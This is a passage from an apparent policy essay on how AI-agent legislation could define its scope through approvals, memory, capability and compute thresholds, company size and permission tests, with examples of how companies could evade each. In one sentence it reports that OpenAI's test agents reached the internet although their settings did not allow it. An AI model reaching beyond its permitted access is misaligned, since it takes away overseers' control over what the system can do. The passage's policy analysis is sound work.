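Companies will try to stay out of a category that costs them money, and token approvals are the easiest way to avoid this one. Weitzel points out that a system could present its recommendation so confidently that the average user approves it automatically. The hospital could also give its manager 400 orders to approve in 20 minutes, which leaves three seconds for each. Or the integrator could bundle 40 purchases into one plan and ask for a single click.

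New York City's Local Law 144 requires companies to have certain hiring software audited for bias. The law covers software that employers use to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Under the city's rules, software meets that description if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer can avoid all three conditions by recording that the interview counted slightly more than the score.

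A statute on agents could close some of these gaps by defining approval. An approval might count only if the person sees what the action will do, has the time and authority to refuse it, and approves it separately from other actions. The regulator could then test the approvals with deliberately wrong orders. This is much easier than checking how much weight a manager gave to a score, although a determined company could warn its managers before a test.

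An integrator could also avoid a statute that covered only "models that change after release" by keeping the weights fixed and letting the agent's memory grow. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* counts only the trained parameters and their architecture as the model. The agent's memory is therefore part of the system, so the statute has to refer to changes in the system. A court in China already had to look beyond the model when it convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app, of producing obscene material. It found that the developers' own additions, not the underlying model, had led the chatbot to produce the material.

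Even the boundaries of a "system" are unclear. Weitzel notes that modern programs constantly call other programs, often with different owners, and that some AI software writes new code for a single task. An integrator could store the agent's notes in another company's database and claim that its own product never changes. The draft could prevent this by counting as memory anything the agent saves and later reads, whoever stores it.

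Integrators could evade the other two features as well. An integrator could attach a fluent but false explanation to every order and argue that the agent isn't opaque. It could also give the agent a 300-page purchasing manual and argue that the goal is now fully specified. An assessor would have to show that the explanation was false or find the gap in the manual, and either task takes more work than writing the explanation or manual did.

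### Incentives not to look

A definition that depends on facts only the company can discover also favours companies that don't look for them, since they can stay out of the category. A company that never reruns last month's orders has no evidence that its agent has changed, and if it never commissions an examiner, nobody has shown that the agent is opaque.

New York's experience suggests this problem is real. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers five months after Local Law 144 took effect, and found audit reports for 18 employers and notices to job applicants for 13. Outsiders couldn't tell whether the other employers were breaking the law or had decided that it didn't cover them. Two employers using the same software could even have different legal duties, depending on how much weight each said it gave the software's score.

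Publishing an audit could also be riskier for a company than not publishing one. The study puts the maximum fine for noncompliance at $547,500 a year, while a discrimination lawsuit based on the audit could cost far more. Consumer Reports' *New Research* quotes the researchers' warning that a company's lawyers may tell it that breaking the law is safer.

The city didn't make up for this with inspections, because its enforcement depended on complaints when the study appeared. In 2025 the state comptroller reviewed 32 companies, among which the city's agency had found one problem, and identified at least 17 possible violations, according to AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics*. The city has since promised stricter enforcement, so compliance may improve. But a law on AI agents would face a harder version of the same problem, because an employer knows whether it uses hiring software, while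 a hospital may not know whether its agent has changed.

### Other ways to decide which systems are covered

Lists of uses are precise and do best on Schuett's test for over-inclusion, but an agent can quickly take on a use that isn't listed.

Capability tests measure what a system can do, so they don't become outdated just because developers find ways to train models with less compute. An early version of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, combined a compute threshold with a capability test. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and also models that developers could reasonably expect to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with that much compute.

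However, test results depend on how hard the tester tries. AISI examined 289 software and hacking tasks and found that agents need to process more text for tasks that take people longer. A tester who caps the amount of text will therefore cut off the longest tasks first and underestimate the agent. A company that wanted to stay below a capability threshold could choose a low cap, so the law would have to set the cap too. Capability tests also don't show whether anyone has given the agent a bank account.

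Thresholds on computing power are easy to check, and a developer can calculate in advance whether it will exceed one. But *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* points out that computing power is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. The proxy has recently weakened. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10^26 operations. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which is no longer in force, used that number as its threshold. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called the disclosure bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring computing power. Another commenter replied that Anthropic's strongest models may still have used more, which seems possible because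 Kaplan wrote only about "most" models.

A lower threshold would cover more models but wouldn't solve the underlying problem. Caputo (2025) argues in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that thresholds based on the first stage of training lose their value when companies improve models in other ways, such as letting them reason for longer before they answer. OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed limits based partly on how well a model predicts text after that first stage. Kaplan sees advantages and drawbacks in this measure. It doesn't reflect what the model learns in the second stage, when developers teach it to write code and solve problems.

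Lawmakers can also regulate the company instead of the model or its use, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommends for the leading developers. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would partly do this by covering developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. An accountant could check the revenue and spending thresholds. Regulating by company may suit rules about developing dangerous models, but it would miss a ten-person integrator that gives a cheap model control of a hospital's budget.

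A permission test suits that integrator better. It covers systems that can spend money, make contracts, change important records or injure people without approval. An inspector can check most of this in a system's settings before anyone uses it, and the test will still make sense when today's models are obsolete. Schuett supports a similar element and gives the example of two virtual assistants, one that reminds people of birthdays and one that can buy things.

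The main weakness is that a system may be able to do more than its settings allow. OpenAI's test agents, for example, reached the internet when their settings did not allow it. The test should therefore cover what the system can actually reach, including any passwords stored where it can read them. A company could also divide a £50,000 budget among ten agents to keep each below a £10,000 limit, so the law would have to apply the limit to the combined budget of all agents working for the same operator on the same task.

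A regulator could add a rebuttable presumption to any of these tests, which treats a system as covered unless the company proves otherwise. The AI Act does this with its computing threshold for general-purpose models. The main advantage is that an integrator can't avoid the duties by failing to check how its agent behaves, because it then has no evidence to rebut the presumption. The disadvantage is the cost of rebuttal, which a large company can afford more easily than a small one. The regulator could reduce that cost by publishing simple grounds for rebuttal, such as a hard spending cap enforced by ordinary software.

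Finally, a regulator could update the definition. The Center for Data Innovation notes that the European Commission can change the AI Act's thresholds itself, while SB 53, California's law on frontier models, requires only an annual reassessment. In the United States, changing a regulation usually takes several months to several years. At the recent pace, the length of the tasks that agents can complete would grow 32-fold during an 18-month rulemaking, so a threshold based on task length could be useless before it took effect. A spending limit would be easier to keep current because it needs little more than an adjustment for inflation.

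Another option is to define the category by comparing new AI models with known ones. LawAI likens this to the way American regulators approve generic drugs by comparing them with drugs already approved. An agent similar enough to a familiar one could avoid extra scrutiny. This might work for an agent with a frozen memory, but the comparison would soon be out of date for one that adds notes to its memory every day.

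| Trigger | Can be checked before use? | What it tends to miss | Easiest evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of uses | Usually | New uses | Describe the use differently |
| Capability test | Yes, after training | What the system has access to | Test with too little effort |
| Computing threshold | Yes, even before training | Efficient models; tools added later | Improve the model in other ways |
| Size of company | Yes | Small integrators | Split the company |
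| Permissions | Mostly | Access that nobody intended | Token approvals, split budgets |

Adams and colleagues raise the more basic alternative of not defining AI at all. A law can regulate conduct, such as letting software spend money without review, whatever technology the software uses. They cite early American telecommunications law, which was written for telephone calls and made the internet hard to classify. They also note that accompanying terms such as "high-risk system" or "consequential decision" often do more than the definition of AI to determine what a statute covers.

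The draft definition supports this, since the phrase "consequential actions without a person approving each one" decided most of the eight cases. A more workable statute would keep that phrase as the test for presuming a system is covered, and use the three features to determine its duties instead. For example, an integrator whose agent can change would have to save copies of it, and one that couldn't explain its agent's decisions would have to accept a lower spending cap. A mistake about a feature would then lead to the wrong duty instead of removing the agent from regulation.

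This version would cover the coding agent, the robotaxi and the trading program, with exemptions where road or financial law already imposes equivalent duties. It would also cover the hospital's budget agent, but not the agent that needs approval for every order, as long as the manager reads the orders. If the sum were low enough, it might cover the old 500-box program too, but the hospital could rebut the presumption in a few minutes by showing the regulator the program's one rule.
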